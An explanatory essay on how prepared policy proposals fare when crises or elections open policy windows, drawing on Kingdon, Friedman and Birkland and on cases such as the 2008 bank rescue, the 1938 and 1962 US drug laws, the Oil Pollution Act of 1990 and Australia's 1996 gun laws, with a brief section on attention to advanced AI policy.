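# Preparing policy ideas before crises and policy windows

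## What a policy window is and why people prepare for one

In April 2008 Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary, visited the chairman of the Federal Reserve with two advisers who had written a plan for a collapse of the banking system. They called it "Break the Glass", after fire alarms kept behind glass, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. The collapse came in September, and the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to carry out one of the plan's four options, according to *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), an account by three people who worked on the rescue.

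People who work on public policy often conclude from cases like this one that proposals prepared in advance shape what governments do when a crisis or a surge of attention suddenly makes action possible. If they are right, much of the work of influencing a government happens years before the government takes an interest, and a group with a finished draft has an advantage over a group with a better idea but no draft. Otherwise, events and political power decide the outcome, and preparing proposals in advance makes little difference.

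### Problems, policies and politics

A policy window is a limited period in which a problem, an available proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a government can adopt a policy. The theory comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of how subjects come to the attention of the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that Kingdon saw noticing a problem, drawing up options and choosing one as three separate streams of activity that can occur in any order. He was arguing against the view that officials first notice a problem, the civil service then draws up options, and someone in charge picks the best one.

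Problems make up one stream. Officials have time for only a few of the many problems they could attend to, and a problem's size has little effect on which ones they choose. Attention often jumps after a focusing event (a sudden, visible harm or shock), though Kingdon thought that even a large event may not hold attention unless it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds". The policy stream consists of proposals that circulate among researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts, whether or not anyone in power is asking for them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of administration, pressure from organised interests and the "national mood", which in practice means what politicians believe attentive voters want.

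A window opens when all three come together. Kingdon calls this coupling, and it usually takes a person to do it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe policy entrepreneurs as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources in promoting a change, and who help with coupling by showing that their preferred solution answers a problem already under discussion. These entrepreneurs may be elected politicians, officials, members of interest groups or private citizens. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, add that they take on the proposal's personal, political or economic risk and assemble the team that promotes it.

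It is less clear how much these people can do by themselves. Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, which implies that their success depends mostly on conditions they don't control. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) reviews later studies in which they had more control, mostly in smaller settings. In London, for example, the mayor could both frame the case for a road congestion charge and act on it.

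Fehsenfeld (2021), in *Enacting Forward-Looking Policy in a Democracy*, studied four efforts in the US Congress, two of which illustrate the streams clearly. By 1970, best-selling books and several serious pollution incidents had made dirty air a national grievance. Both parties wanted credit for acting, and Congress passed the Clean Air Act almost unanimously despite flaws that people admitted at the time. In 2009, supporters of cap and trade, which sets a declining limit on greenhouse gas emissions and lets firms buy and sell permits, had studies showing it was technically feasible. Large majorities of voters told pollsters they favoured action on climate change but ranked it near the bottom of their concerns. The bill passed the House narrowly and never came to a vote in the Senate.

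Fehsenfeld is a retired businessman who calls the work exploratory, and four chosen cases cannot establish much. Still, the pair suggests that preparation has limited effect, since a well-studied proposal with little public demand failed while a rougher one with plenty of demand became law.

### Softening up

Kingdon thought that proposals have to come first because attention shifts quickly to a subject and away again, while a workable proposal for a major change takes years or even decades to develop. By the time a window opens, he wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch".

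Most of those years go into what Kingdon called softening up. Somebody tries out an idea at lunch or in a paper. A legislator introduces a bill, witnesses testify about it, critics object, and the drafters amend it and recirculate it. In a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon likens this to natural selection. Ideas float about in a "policy primeval soup", collide and combine, and the soup changes more through the recombination of old elements than through the arrival of new ones. To survive, a proposal has to look technically workable, fit the values of specialists in the field, have a tolerable cost, be acceptable to the public (or to the part of it that matters) and stand a reasonable chance with elected politicians. The proposal changes along the way, often into a slimmer version, and people stop finding it strange.

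A ready solution may also help to open the window, since politicians have little reason to dwell on problems they cannot fix. Drawing on Kingdon, Cairney and Zahariadis say that a problem may get sustained attention only when policymakers know that a solution exists.

A solution can end up serving a problem that its designers did not foresee. Kingdon borrowed this idea from a 1972 model of organisations by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who described "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". For example, in December 2007 the US Treasury and the mortgage industry announced a fast-track procedure for refinancing risky home loans or freezing their interest rates, because officials expected scheduled rate rises to push borrowers into foreclosure. Swagel (2009), one of the two advisers behind the "Break the Glass" memo, concedes that the rate rises were not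 the main cause of foreclosures, but the Treasury kept the procedure anyway. By his account, it became the groundwork for the loan-modification scheme that the federal deposit insurer promoted to wide acclaim in the autumn of 2008. Swagel was defending his own department's record, so this claim deserves some caution.

A government can shorten the softening-up process by importing a proposal that another country or an international body has already worked through, but the conditions for using the proposal don't come with it. Cairney points out that most countries agreed to the same package of tobacco controls under a World Health Organization convention, but very few had political environments in which it was likely to be adopted.

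Severe crises are a more awkward exception. Cairney cites a 1993 study of British policy by Peter Hall, who found that on rare occasions a crisis discredited both the prevailing ideas and the people who held them, and the usual tests of feasibility no longer applied. If that is right, circulating an idea for years may matter least in some of the emergencies that people most want to prepare for, though having a draft would presumably still help.

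The theory remains popular as practical advice. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) bases four strategies for policymakers on this literature, and counts a policy idea as adopted once a government has chosen it over competing ideas and formally made it public policy. The theory is weaker as science. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles applying the framework between 2014 and 2022, covering 66 countries, and they report a persistent complaint that analysts use Kingdon's terms but not his definitions.

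A worse difficulty with using the theory as evidence that preparation works is that, after a government has adopted a policy, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment, and call the combination a window. Kingdon gives a good reason why preparation could matter, but finding out whether it did in a particular case requires asking what the government would have done without the prepared draft.

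### "The ideas that are lying around"

Two years before Kingdon's book appeared, the economist Milton Friedman made the case for preparation in his 1982 preface to a reissue of *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), his defence of free markets and limited government. He wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that when one occurs "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He therefore saw the basic function of people like himself as developing alternatives to existing policies and keeping them available "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

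The passage runs together three claims:

1. Real change requires a crisis.
2. When a crisis comes, the ideas available at that moment determine what governments do.
3. So people who want change should develop ideas and keep them available.

The claim that change requires a crisis is too strong if taken literally. Kingdon found that elections and new administrations also open policy windows, and Cairney cites a quantitative study of Canada by Michael Howlett suggesting that elections open them most often. The rest of the argument mostly holds, because people who have a draft ready also benefit from an election, and elections are easier to plan for than random shocks.

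Friedman's argument depends mostly on his claim about available ideas, which has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading, that no government can adopt a policy nobody has thought of, is close to a truism. On the strong reading, the stock of ideas determines the outcome. But many ideas are available at any time, some of them conflicting, and Friedman does not explain how governments choose among them.

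The word "ideas" also covers things as different as a slogan and a bill. Cairney describes how British policymakers took up "prevention", the aim of moving public services from reacting to trouble towards intervening early in people's lives. Enthusiasm was high, but there was little discussion of specific ways to do it. The idea was already in circulation when a policy window opened for it, but the commitment often proved too vague to put into practice.

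Elsewhere in the preface, Friedman attributed the change in the climate of opinion since the 1960s to experience, including inflation, high taxes and the Vietnam War, and denied that his book or others like it had caused it. He thought experience also explained why Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election overwhelmingly and Ronald Reagan won overwhelmingly in 1980 with what he considered essentially the same programme. This fits a limited version of the claim, in which preparation influences which policies a government adopts but has little effect on when it adopts them.

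His own tally is discouraging even for that version. The 1962 book listed fourteen government activities that he thought were unjustified. Twenty years later, by his count, the United States had ended one of them, military conscription, and had moved further from his principles on many of the others.

Even if the first two claims are true, they are not enough to justify the advice to keep ideas available. The window may never open, or it may open after the proposal is out of date, and the people preparing it could have spent those years on something else.

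### The long-term future and advanced AI

The advice appeals especially to people mainly concerned with the long-term future, including the risk that a new technology causes a catastrophe. Governments seldom legislate with distant harms in mind, so it matters more to be prepared when they might. Fehsenfeld blames this short-term focus on short election cycles, news media that favour the dramatic and the urgent, and interest groups that lobby for near-term benefits. He considers openings for forward-looking laws in Congress so rare that legislators should take one when it comes and repair the law later.

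Someone who cares about people living centuries from now has no special reason to want influence this year instead of in ten years. Research done now may give them more influence at a later, decisive moment than campaigning would give them today. This is a reason for patience only if the decisive moment is some way off, and people with the same goals disagree about how far off it is.

For many of them, that technology is advanced AI, and proposals about it use a few technical terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Training compute is the total number of computing operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a stated number of operations, such as 10^26. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such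 as assist a cyberattack.

The 2023 surge was the rise in government attention to advanced AI between November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and the end of 2023. Heads of government took up a subject they had mostly left to specialists, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each announced or agreed measures on the most capable models. Their attention followed a product that anyone with a web browser could try and public warnings from some of the researchers who had built the field, rather than a disaster.

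## How windows open and close

The 2023 surge came with almost no notice, whereas the date of the 2024 US presidential election was known years in advance. Kingdon counted both unpredictable and predictable openings as policy windows, but people have to prepare for them differently.

### Scheduled and unscheduled windows

Some windows open on a known date. Most governments write a budget every year, most elections follow a calendar, and when a law has an expiry date the legislature must renew it, amend it or let it lapse. Other windows follow a disaster, a scandal or a technical surprise, such as a product that does something officials had assumed was years away.

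A preparer can work backwards from a known date. Someone who wants money in next year's budget can find out when the finance ministry stops accepting bids and who will write the relevant chapter, then give that person a costed proposal a month before the deadline. Cairney and Zahariadis add that recurrent windows last for a predictable time, so competition is fairly orderly. After a natural catastrophe, nobody knows how long the window will stay open, and advocates for many different issues rush to finish first. A preparer can still draft a proposal for a type of event, such as a bank failure or a flood, leave the details blank, and keep the draft and a list of people to call up to date.

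The argument for a proposal also depends on what opened the window. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, distinguishes between two strategies. In one, advocates attach a worked-out solution to something policymakers already see as a problem. In the other, they use a political moment, such as a change of government, to sell a favourite proposal. After a bridge collapse, an advocate has to argue that the proposal would make another collapse less likely, whereas after an election they have to show that it suits the winner's programme. The same draft may therefore need both arguments.

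Windows also vary in size. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airport security, national defence and civil liberties all came up for decision at the same time. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a study of a much smaller window, in municipal emergency management, where the policy change was a $100,000 purchase of equipment.

Unscheduled windows may be rarer than scheduled ones, though people who quote Friedman usually have the unscheduled kind in mind. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, used time-series data on mentions of issues for his finding about Canadian elections, and Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, note that random openings seemed rare. This is a finding about one country, and a count of windows gives each equal weight, even though a single bank rescue may matter more than a dozen ordinary budgets.

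### Disasters and organised groups

Disasters do not always open policy windows. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some events change government agendas and others do not. He defines a focusing event partly as one whose harm officials and the public learn of at almost the same time, which gives officials little chance to manage the news beforehand.

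In *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, a lecture on this research, Birkland (2005) treated agenda change as an increase in attention to the disaster. His model explained that increase by media coverage, deaths and damage, the area affected, how many people mobilised to discuss the issue, and the tone of their comments on policy. The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes.

He also examined what witnesses told Congress. When earthquake witnesses were not discussing a specific event, they talked mainly about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards, which gave them a policy to defend and extend. Hurricane witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not they had a particular storm in mind, and mostly asked for help with the damage.

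Birkland attributes much of this to organisation. Scientists founded the Seismological Society of America in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, and structural engineers later built their own discipline. With allies such as Frank Press, science adviser to President Carter, they kept earthquakes on the agenda and won a national programme in 1977. The professional community concerned with hurricanes was much smaller, and Congress did not create a comparable wind-hazard programme, modelled on the earthquake one, until 2004.

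California's record shows how often these specialists secured state measures after earthquakes, including one earthquake in another country. The table lists most of the state measures that Birkland links to particular events.

| Earthquake | Measures that followed |
|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | Field Act on school buildings and Riley Act, 1933 |
| San Fernando, 1971 | Fault-zoning act, 1972; hospital safety and ground-motion instrument acts, 1973; Seismic Safety Commission act, 1975 |
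| Coalinga, 1983 | Law on unreinforced masonry buildings, 1986 |
| Mexico City, 1985 | State hazard-reduction act and essential-services buildings act, 1986 |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Bond measure for public buildings and hazard-mapping act, 1990 |
| Northridge, 1994 | Hospital retrofit and marine oil terminal programmes, 1994 |

Birkland lists several differences between the two hazards besides organisation. Nobody can give a useful warning of an earthquake, which makes people dread it more. Large earthquakes kept striking the same state, while hurricane damage was scattered. Engineers can strengthen a building against earthquakes, but reducing hurricane losses often means restricting where people may build, which voters dislike. With only a few hazards to compare, he cannot cleanly separate the effect of an organised profession from the effect of an easier problem.

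Organisation may not fully explain why policy changes after a disaster. After Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, the state tightened its building code, set up a catastrophe fund and later began spending $10 million a year on reducing losses, even though hurricane specialists were still a small group. The damage was probably severe enough to partly make up for their limited organisation. Birkland's account also could not include Hurricane Katrina, which struck a few months after he spoke and which Cairney and Zahariadis count as a catalyst for substantial change.

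Some organised groups want a policy window to stay closed. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the events he examined changed the dominant issues in their policy area, and that groups often tried either to expand an issue or to contain it. They do this partly by arguing about the cause. After the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the competing explanations included an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference. Blaming the captain might lead to new rules about crews, while calling the accident an act of God gives little reason for a new law. Someone who has prepared a proposal therefore also needs an explanation of the cause that fits it, and has to get that explanation heard before a rival one becomes accepted.

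A German case supports the same conclusion. In 2020 there was a series of COVID-19 outbreaks among meat industry workers, and that July a law to protect them reached the government's agenda. Möck, Vogeler and colleagues (2023), in *Relational coupling of multiple streams*, accept that the outbreaks can count as policy windows, but argue that they do not by themselves explain why the law reached the agenda.

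### Long stability and sudden change

Kingdon's theory explains change better than stability, and most policies stay much the same from one year to the next. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones addressed this in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* with their theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which short bursts of rapid change interrupt long periods of policy stability.

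The stability comes from what they call a policy monopoly, in which a small set of people controls both the accepted definition of an issue and access to the institutions that decide it. US civilian nuclear power is the classic example. In the 1950s a federal agency and a single congressional committee dominated the subject, and both presented it as a promising technology. Critics later took their safety concerns to courts, state regulators and other committees, and the monopoly broke down.

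Limited attention keeps such arrangements in place. Political leaders leave most issues to specialists, who make small adjustments. When an issue attracts wide attention, much of it is critical. Newcomers redefine the issue and bring in institutions with no stake in the old policy, and a large change can follow quickly.

To measure this, Baumgartner, Jones and their collaborators built a public database, the Policy Agendas Project, with a common codebook so that researchers could compare government activity across subjects and decades. Their best-known result concerns budgets. If spending on each programme responded smoothly to many small, unrelated pressures, a chart of yearly percentage changes would look roughly like a bell curve. The actual charts have a taller peak and fatter tails than a bell curve, which means that programmes have more years of almost no change and more years of very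 large change. Cairney and Jones report that researchers found the same basic pattern in the United States and seven other countries, and called it a "general law of public budgets".

The pattern is good evidence that governments change policy in bursts, but it does not show when the next burst will come or whether anyone had already drafted the policy adopted during the last one.

Kingdon thought specialists had to get used to a proposal over years, a process he called softening up. Baumgartner and Jones found that a radical change may need less of this if its advocates take it to an institution with little commitment to existing policy. Cairney and Jones treat this as something that happens in some cases, not as a refutation of Kingdon. Someone preparing a proposal still faces a choice between winning over the specialists who run a policy and finding a forum where they have less influence,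 because going to another forum may spoil the effort to win them over.

### How long attention lasts

The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of fading attention in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. A bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event or series of events alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly.
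3. People realise how much a solution would cost, including what some of them would have to give up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The issue settles at a low level of attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs expected the cycle only for problems that hurt a minority of people, arise from arrangements benefiting many others or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough to hold an audience. He also thought that the agencies and programmes created during the second stage often outlived the public's enthusiasm. On his account, a group with a finished proposal gains most by moving before the third stage, when people start adding up the cost. Hiding a proposal's cost may get it through faster, but it will have fewer supporters later.

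Downs described how public attention fades but not how quickly, and any single figure would probably mislead. California's earthquake laws give a rough idea of how much the timing varies within one subject. The Long Beach earthquake led to legislation in the same year, while the laws linked to San Fernando came one, two and four years later. The public was unlikely to still be thinking about San Fernando in 1975, so the later laws probably depended more on specialists who were still paying attention. These examples include only earthquakes that produced laws, however, and the record would look less encouraging if it included proposals that were not passed in time.

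Brookings cites research suggesting that social media speeds up attention cycles and shortens attention spans. It also describes a 2024 study by Schiff of whether public attention to AI on social media shaped the agenda of the US Congress. Public attention led congressional attention on AI's economic effects, but not on its ethics. A surge of public interest can therefore fail to advance a particular proposal.

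### From the agenda to a decision

Kingdon mainly explained how governments come to seriously consider acting on a subject. Many proposals reach that stage but are never adopted. *Straightening the three streams* (Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer, 2015) addresses this by adding a second round of coupling, worked out for parliamentary systems.

In the first round, an agenda window opens and a policy entrepreneur joins a proposal to a problem or a political opportunity. If that works, the proposal moves onto the decision agenda and a decision window opens. A political entrepreneur then has to assemble the votes. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, define this person as an elected leader, such as the relevant minister, who actively supports the idea. Unlike the policy entrepreneur, the political entrepreneur relies on package deals, concessions and some manipulation.

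The American cap-and-trade bill of 2009 passed the first stage and failed at the second. It had leaders willing to put it forward but never gained enough support in the Senate. Herweg and colleagues argue that a government is very likely to act once a problem seems to threaten its re-election. Climate change ranked too low among voters' concerns to pose that threat, so senators took little electoral risk by doing nothing.

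More technical work would probably not have saved that bill. A think tank can write the legal text, estimate the cost and answer objections, but it can't offer a senator a road in their state in exchange for a vote on climate. It can still help negotiators by working out in advance which parts of the proposal they could give up without wrecking it.

Brookings describes a further revision by Øvald (2024), who argues that the first window produces a commitment to act, not a completed proposal. If so, a government may promise something while attention is high and work out its content later, when fewer people are watching. Preparation would then still be useful after attention had faded, and a group that stopped working once the promise was made would miss the stage at which others decided what it meant.

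### Can anyone test the theory?

Critics complain that the framework is a metaphor loose enough to fit any outcome. After a government adopts a policy, an analyst can always say that a window was open, and after a proposal fails, that the window was closed or the entrepreneur lacked skill. Paul Sabatier, who developed a rival theory of policymaking, was among those who objected that windows seem to be convenient explanations added after the fact.

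Leading users of the framework do not always agree on what opens a window. Herweg and colleagues hold that a problem or a political change can open one, but that developments among the proposals themselves never can. Cairney and Zahariadis accept that a solution's growing acceptability can open one. Zahariadis co-wrote both papers. The disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to finish a draft proposal, because only on the second view could that work help open a window.

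Kingdon thought that a proposal which looked technically unworkable would usually fail. Cairney and Zahariadis describe a Chinese case in which the bureaucracy could not handle an otherwise acceptable proposal by routine means, and this drew in the stronger government attention needed to change established rules. Cairney and Jones say this finding almost contradicts a key part of Kingdon's theory, yet it has remained in the literature as an application of the theory.

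Cairney and Zahariadis reply by turning the framework into five propositions that could be wrong:

1. An issue is more likely to count as a problem if a valued indicator changes suddenly, many people are affected, it sets a precedent, or a focusing event occurs.
2. Whether a proposal is available depends on its technical feasibility, its cost and its fit with the values of specialists.
3. Policymakers are more receptive to proposals that they "own", that suit the national mood and that powerful interest groups do not strongly oppose.
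4. Policy entrepreneurs are more likely to join the streams if they persist, have access to people in power and build lasting coalitions.
5. An issue is more likely to reach the top of the agenda if a skilled entrepreneur shows policymakers, during an open window, that an available and well-received solution would solve it.

The fifth comes closest to the claim that preparation works, although it concerns getting on the agenda, not adoption. A fair test would need to identify the skilled entrepreneurs and the open windows before anyone knew the result. Cairney and Zahariadis suggest judging skill by persistence and access to important institutions, which researchers can at least record in advance. Cairney and Zahariadis also admit that the field has not adequately answered how to tell when a window has opened.

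Researchers have seldom run such tests. A review by Jones and others found that 311 of the 1,933 publications citing the framework since 2000 actually applied it. Of those 311, 88% were qualitative and about one in eight (39) stated clear hypotheses. Cairney and Jones then read 41 studies closely, most of them from a list that Zahariadis had chosen to show the literature at its best. Only three tested hypotheses, and they examined such different things that their results, taken together, show little.

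One of those three was Howlett's work on Canada. Another, a survey about preventing violence in Texas schools, went against the theory because the same people were raising the problem and devising the solutions, so the two streams were not separate. Herweg and colleagues answer such findings by treating the separation as a conceptual device, so streams need only behave as if they were independent. That may be a sensible way to organise a case study, but it means that findings like the Texas one no longer count against the assumption.

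Newer work is somewhat more disciplined. DeLeo and colleagues describe an international network of scholars who now share hypotheses. In *Methods and Best Practices in Multiple Streams Applications*, Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer state a core hypothesis for case studies, that agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change. Testing this requires cases with and without agenda change. Cairney and Jones mention two studies of streams that failed to join, one in Burkina Faso and one in India, but they class the Indian study among those that engage with the framework only superficially.

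## What makes a proposal ready to adopt

A proposal's readiness depends on whether the people whose approval it needs could accept it and on how much of the work of carrying it out is already done. A legislature, for example, can pass only a finished bill, yet analysts of policy windows usually treat a proposal as either available or unavailable.

### Kingdon's survival criteria

Kingdon's criteria of technical feasibility, fit with values, tolerable cost and public acceptability all concern whether people will accept a proposal.

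*Public health policy and walking in England*, a study of a 2008 policy window, describes technical feasibility as how easily people can put a sound idea into practice. It helps to have evidence from a place that has already tried the idea. *Understanding Health Promotion Policy Processes* reports interviews about a health programme that the Australian state of Victoria adopted. Interviewees said that experience with the same approach elsewhere had helped to show that it was workable. A senior decision-maker also pointed to its low cost compared with other ways of preventing obesity.

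Accounts differ on whose values count. Herweg and colleagues refer to the values of the policy community, the specialists who discuss and revise proposals. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* refers to the values of decision makers. A proposal may well have to satisfy both groups, since a minister who likes an idea will often ask specialists about it, and a proposal that specialists approve still needs decision makers' votes.

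Drafters have to guess whether the public will accept a proposal that most voters have never heard of. Even if they guess correctly, the proposal may not win a majority in the legislature.

The criteria explain why weak proposals disappear better than they predict which of the others will pass. For example, Jones (1989), in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation*, recounts the history of an American oil spill bill he sponsored as a congressman. The bill made spillers liable for damage and created a compensation fund financed by a fee on oil, so taxpayers would not have to pay. The House passed it by 322 votes to 59 in 1977, but it did not become law until 1990.

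### From an idea to a rehearsed plan

The other part of readiness is how far people have developed the proposal. There is no standard scale for this, but seven stages cover most of the work.

| Stage | What someone has settled | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | What the government should do and why | Officials notice the problem but have nothing to propose |
| Options memo | The main alternatives, with their costs and likely objections | Officials compare options in a hurry or take the first one offered |
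| Legal text | The exact words a legislature or minister would adopt | Supporters agree on a phrase and later find they meant different things by it |
| Identified authority | Which law allows the action, and who may use it | Officials know what to do but have no power to do it |
| Budget | How much it costs and who pays | The power exists but nobody can afford to use it |
| Responsible body | Which organisation does the work | Agencies compete for the job, or each leaves it to the others |
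| Rehearsal | Whether the people involved can do it in time | They discover the faults during the emergency |

Proposals don't always go through the stages in this order. In 1986 Congress approved a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to finance a new oil spill fund, but removed the other oil spill provisions from the bill. NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, describes the fund as only "theoretically created" that year, because it lacked authorisation until 1990.

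An older federal cleanup fund had the opposite problem. The law allowed it to hold $35 million, but Jones reports that it never held more than about $24 million and was down to $7.3 million in June 1989. By then Exxon had spent over $200 million cleaning up the spill from its tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which had run aground in Alaska that March.

In Victoria, two government departments lacked the capacity to oversee the health programme, so they needed an outside organisation to deliver it. Negotiations over which organisation to use caused conflict among public health groups.

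Rehearsal is easy to skip because a plan can look complete without it. In its contingency plan for the part of Alaska where the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, the oil industry promised to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. The response barge was out of service when the accident happened and took more than twelve hours to arrive. A realistic drill that week would probably have exposed the problem.

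One group can seldom do all of this work. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) argue in *Who Is a Stream* that one set of people defines problems, another designs policy tools and a third fights to get them adopted. Some designers favour a particular tool, such as emissions trading, whatever the problem. Someone therefore has to carry the proposal between these groups. Brookings describes research by Valin and Huitema on how experts in European water policy repeatedly adjusted their technical advice to make it politically workable. A group that hands over an options memo, however good, may find that nobody makes these adjustments.

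### Two bills that were already in Congress

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars commonly describe new regulatory laws as following crises, tragedies or scandals. In two of the best-known American cases, however, the bill existed before the tragedy.

The first is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that by the early 1930s people widely agreed that the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was obsolete, but disagreed bitterly about how to replace it. A new bill reached Congress in 1933. Its supporters were helped by an exhibit of bad products, all of them legal according to FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act*, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". By 1937 the two sides had resolved most of their arguments, but Congress had stalled.

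That autumn the S. E. Massengill company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, dissolved in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995) puts the number of deaths at 105. Many of the dead were children. No rule required the company to test the drug for safety, and Ryan, in *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, notes that mislabelling was the most serious charge prosecutors could bring. President Roosevelt signed the new Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths.

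Drafts written before the poisonings already covered most of the Act's subjects, including cosmetics, medical devices, food standards and false claims about medicines. But the rule that made the Act famous, that a manufacturer must show a new drug is safe before selling it, came from the reaction to the deaths. According to the FDA's own history, the public outcry "reshaped the drug provisions" as well as pushing the bill through. Congress would probably have passed some drug safety law after 105 deaths even if nobody had prepared one. If so, the five years of drafting mainly secured the rest of the Act, which had little to do with the disaster.

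The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 took longer to pass. Jones's committee held its first hearings in 1975 and approved a bill in every Congress after that, and the full House passed a version in five of them. The main obstacle was preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The House bill originally replaced state liability laws and cleanup funds with a single national system, which the Senate would not accept.

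Several large oil spills occurred while the bill was pending. The tanker *Argo Merchant* leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons near Nantucket in December 1976. The *Amoco Cadiz* lost 68 million gallons off France in 1978, and a Mexican well, Ixtoc I, blew out in 1979 and released at least 125 million. Congress still passed no law for over a decade, despite a written bill, strong support in the House and two spills much larger than the *Exxon Valdez* spill of almost 11 million gallons. Those two happened outside the United States, which may partly explain why they had less effect on Congress.

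The bill also lost out to a less developed one. In 1980 supporters of the oil bill added it to hazardous waste legislation, which had become urgent because of contaminated communities such as Love Canal in New York. Jones's committee had thought hazardous waste needed more study. Congress dropped the oil provisions and passed the hazardous waste law, which became known as "Superfund", a nickname first used for the oil fund. The Reagan administration then opposed the oil bill until 1984.

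By the start of 1989, negotiations had gone on for fourteen years. NOAA's *30 Years Ago* records that Jones introduced the new version on 16 March, eight days before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. The Senate passed its bill that August and the House followed in November, by 375 votes to 5. Then negotiators from the two chambers got stuck. In June 1990, Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, reported that little had happened still, and suggested that recent tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might help. Both chambers approved the final text with no votes against it, and President Bush signed it on 18 August, 17 months after the spill. Mulkern (2010), in *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill*, notes that it took this long even though both parties, the industry and environmental groups agreed there should be a law.

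The Act has nine titles. The first, on liability and compensation, and the last, on the trust fund, come largely from the older bills, though the final text dropped preemption and let states keep stricter rules. Much of the material on preventing and responding to spills was new. An Alaskan commission investigated the accident in 1989, and according to vLex's *The Oil Pollution Act Of 1990*, Congress included almost all of its recommendations.

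The older provisions were also closer to being usable. The liability rules applied to any spill after the Act became law, but the requirement for companies to have approved response plans depended on regulations that nobody had written yet. Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* estimated from the deadlines that the first ship would probably not sail under an approved plan until August 1993. Technical rules take time to write, but some of that work could have started before the accident.

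### How thalidomide changed a bill about drug prices

A pending bill can also pass for a reason its author did not have in mind. In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on high drug prices. His 1961 bill would have made drug companies license their patents to competitors after three years. It also required companies to prove that a drug worked, partly because Kefauver thought patients were paying high prices for new drugs that were no better than old ones.

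The industry objected, and by the early summer of 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had removed the bill's patent provisions and weakened much of the rest. In July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept a sedative called thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress strengthened the bill and passed it without opposition, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the story appeared.

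Legislators did not restore the patent provisions. Thalidomide gave them a reason to regulate how companies tested drugs, but no particular reason to make drugs cheaper. Some of the new law fit the scandal, such as tighter control of experimental drugs, since the company had given thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients. The rule on proving efficacy fit less well, because thalidomide worked as a sedative. The problem was its safety, and Kelsey had used the 1938 Act to block it.

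Kefauver's staff had still written a requirement that changed medicine, and had it ready when Congress wanted a drug law. But a group that cared only about prices would have spent almost three years preparing a bill and got very little of what it wanted. If a proposal has several parts, its authors should expect a crisis to help only the parts that seem relevant to it, and should decide beforehand whether they would accept those parts alone.

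### Port Arthur and Sandy Hook

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's federal and state police ministers agreed to ban most civilians from owning semi-automatic rifles and semi-automatic or pump-action shotguns. They also agreed to register every firearm and to require each owner to give a genuine reason for having one. The federal government paid for a compulsory buyback with a temporary increase in a health levy, and owners handed in more than 600,000 guns.

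Ministers could not have designed all of this in twelve days. After two mass shootings in Melbourne in 1987, Australian governments had set up a National Committee on Violence, which recommended uniform gun laws and registration in its 1990 report. Police ministers had discussed similar measures several times since. In 1996 they reached an agreement, and the states still had to pass their own laws, which took some of them much longer. But the earlier committee work let ministers spend the meeting deciding whether to act instead of working out what to do.

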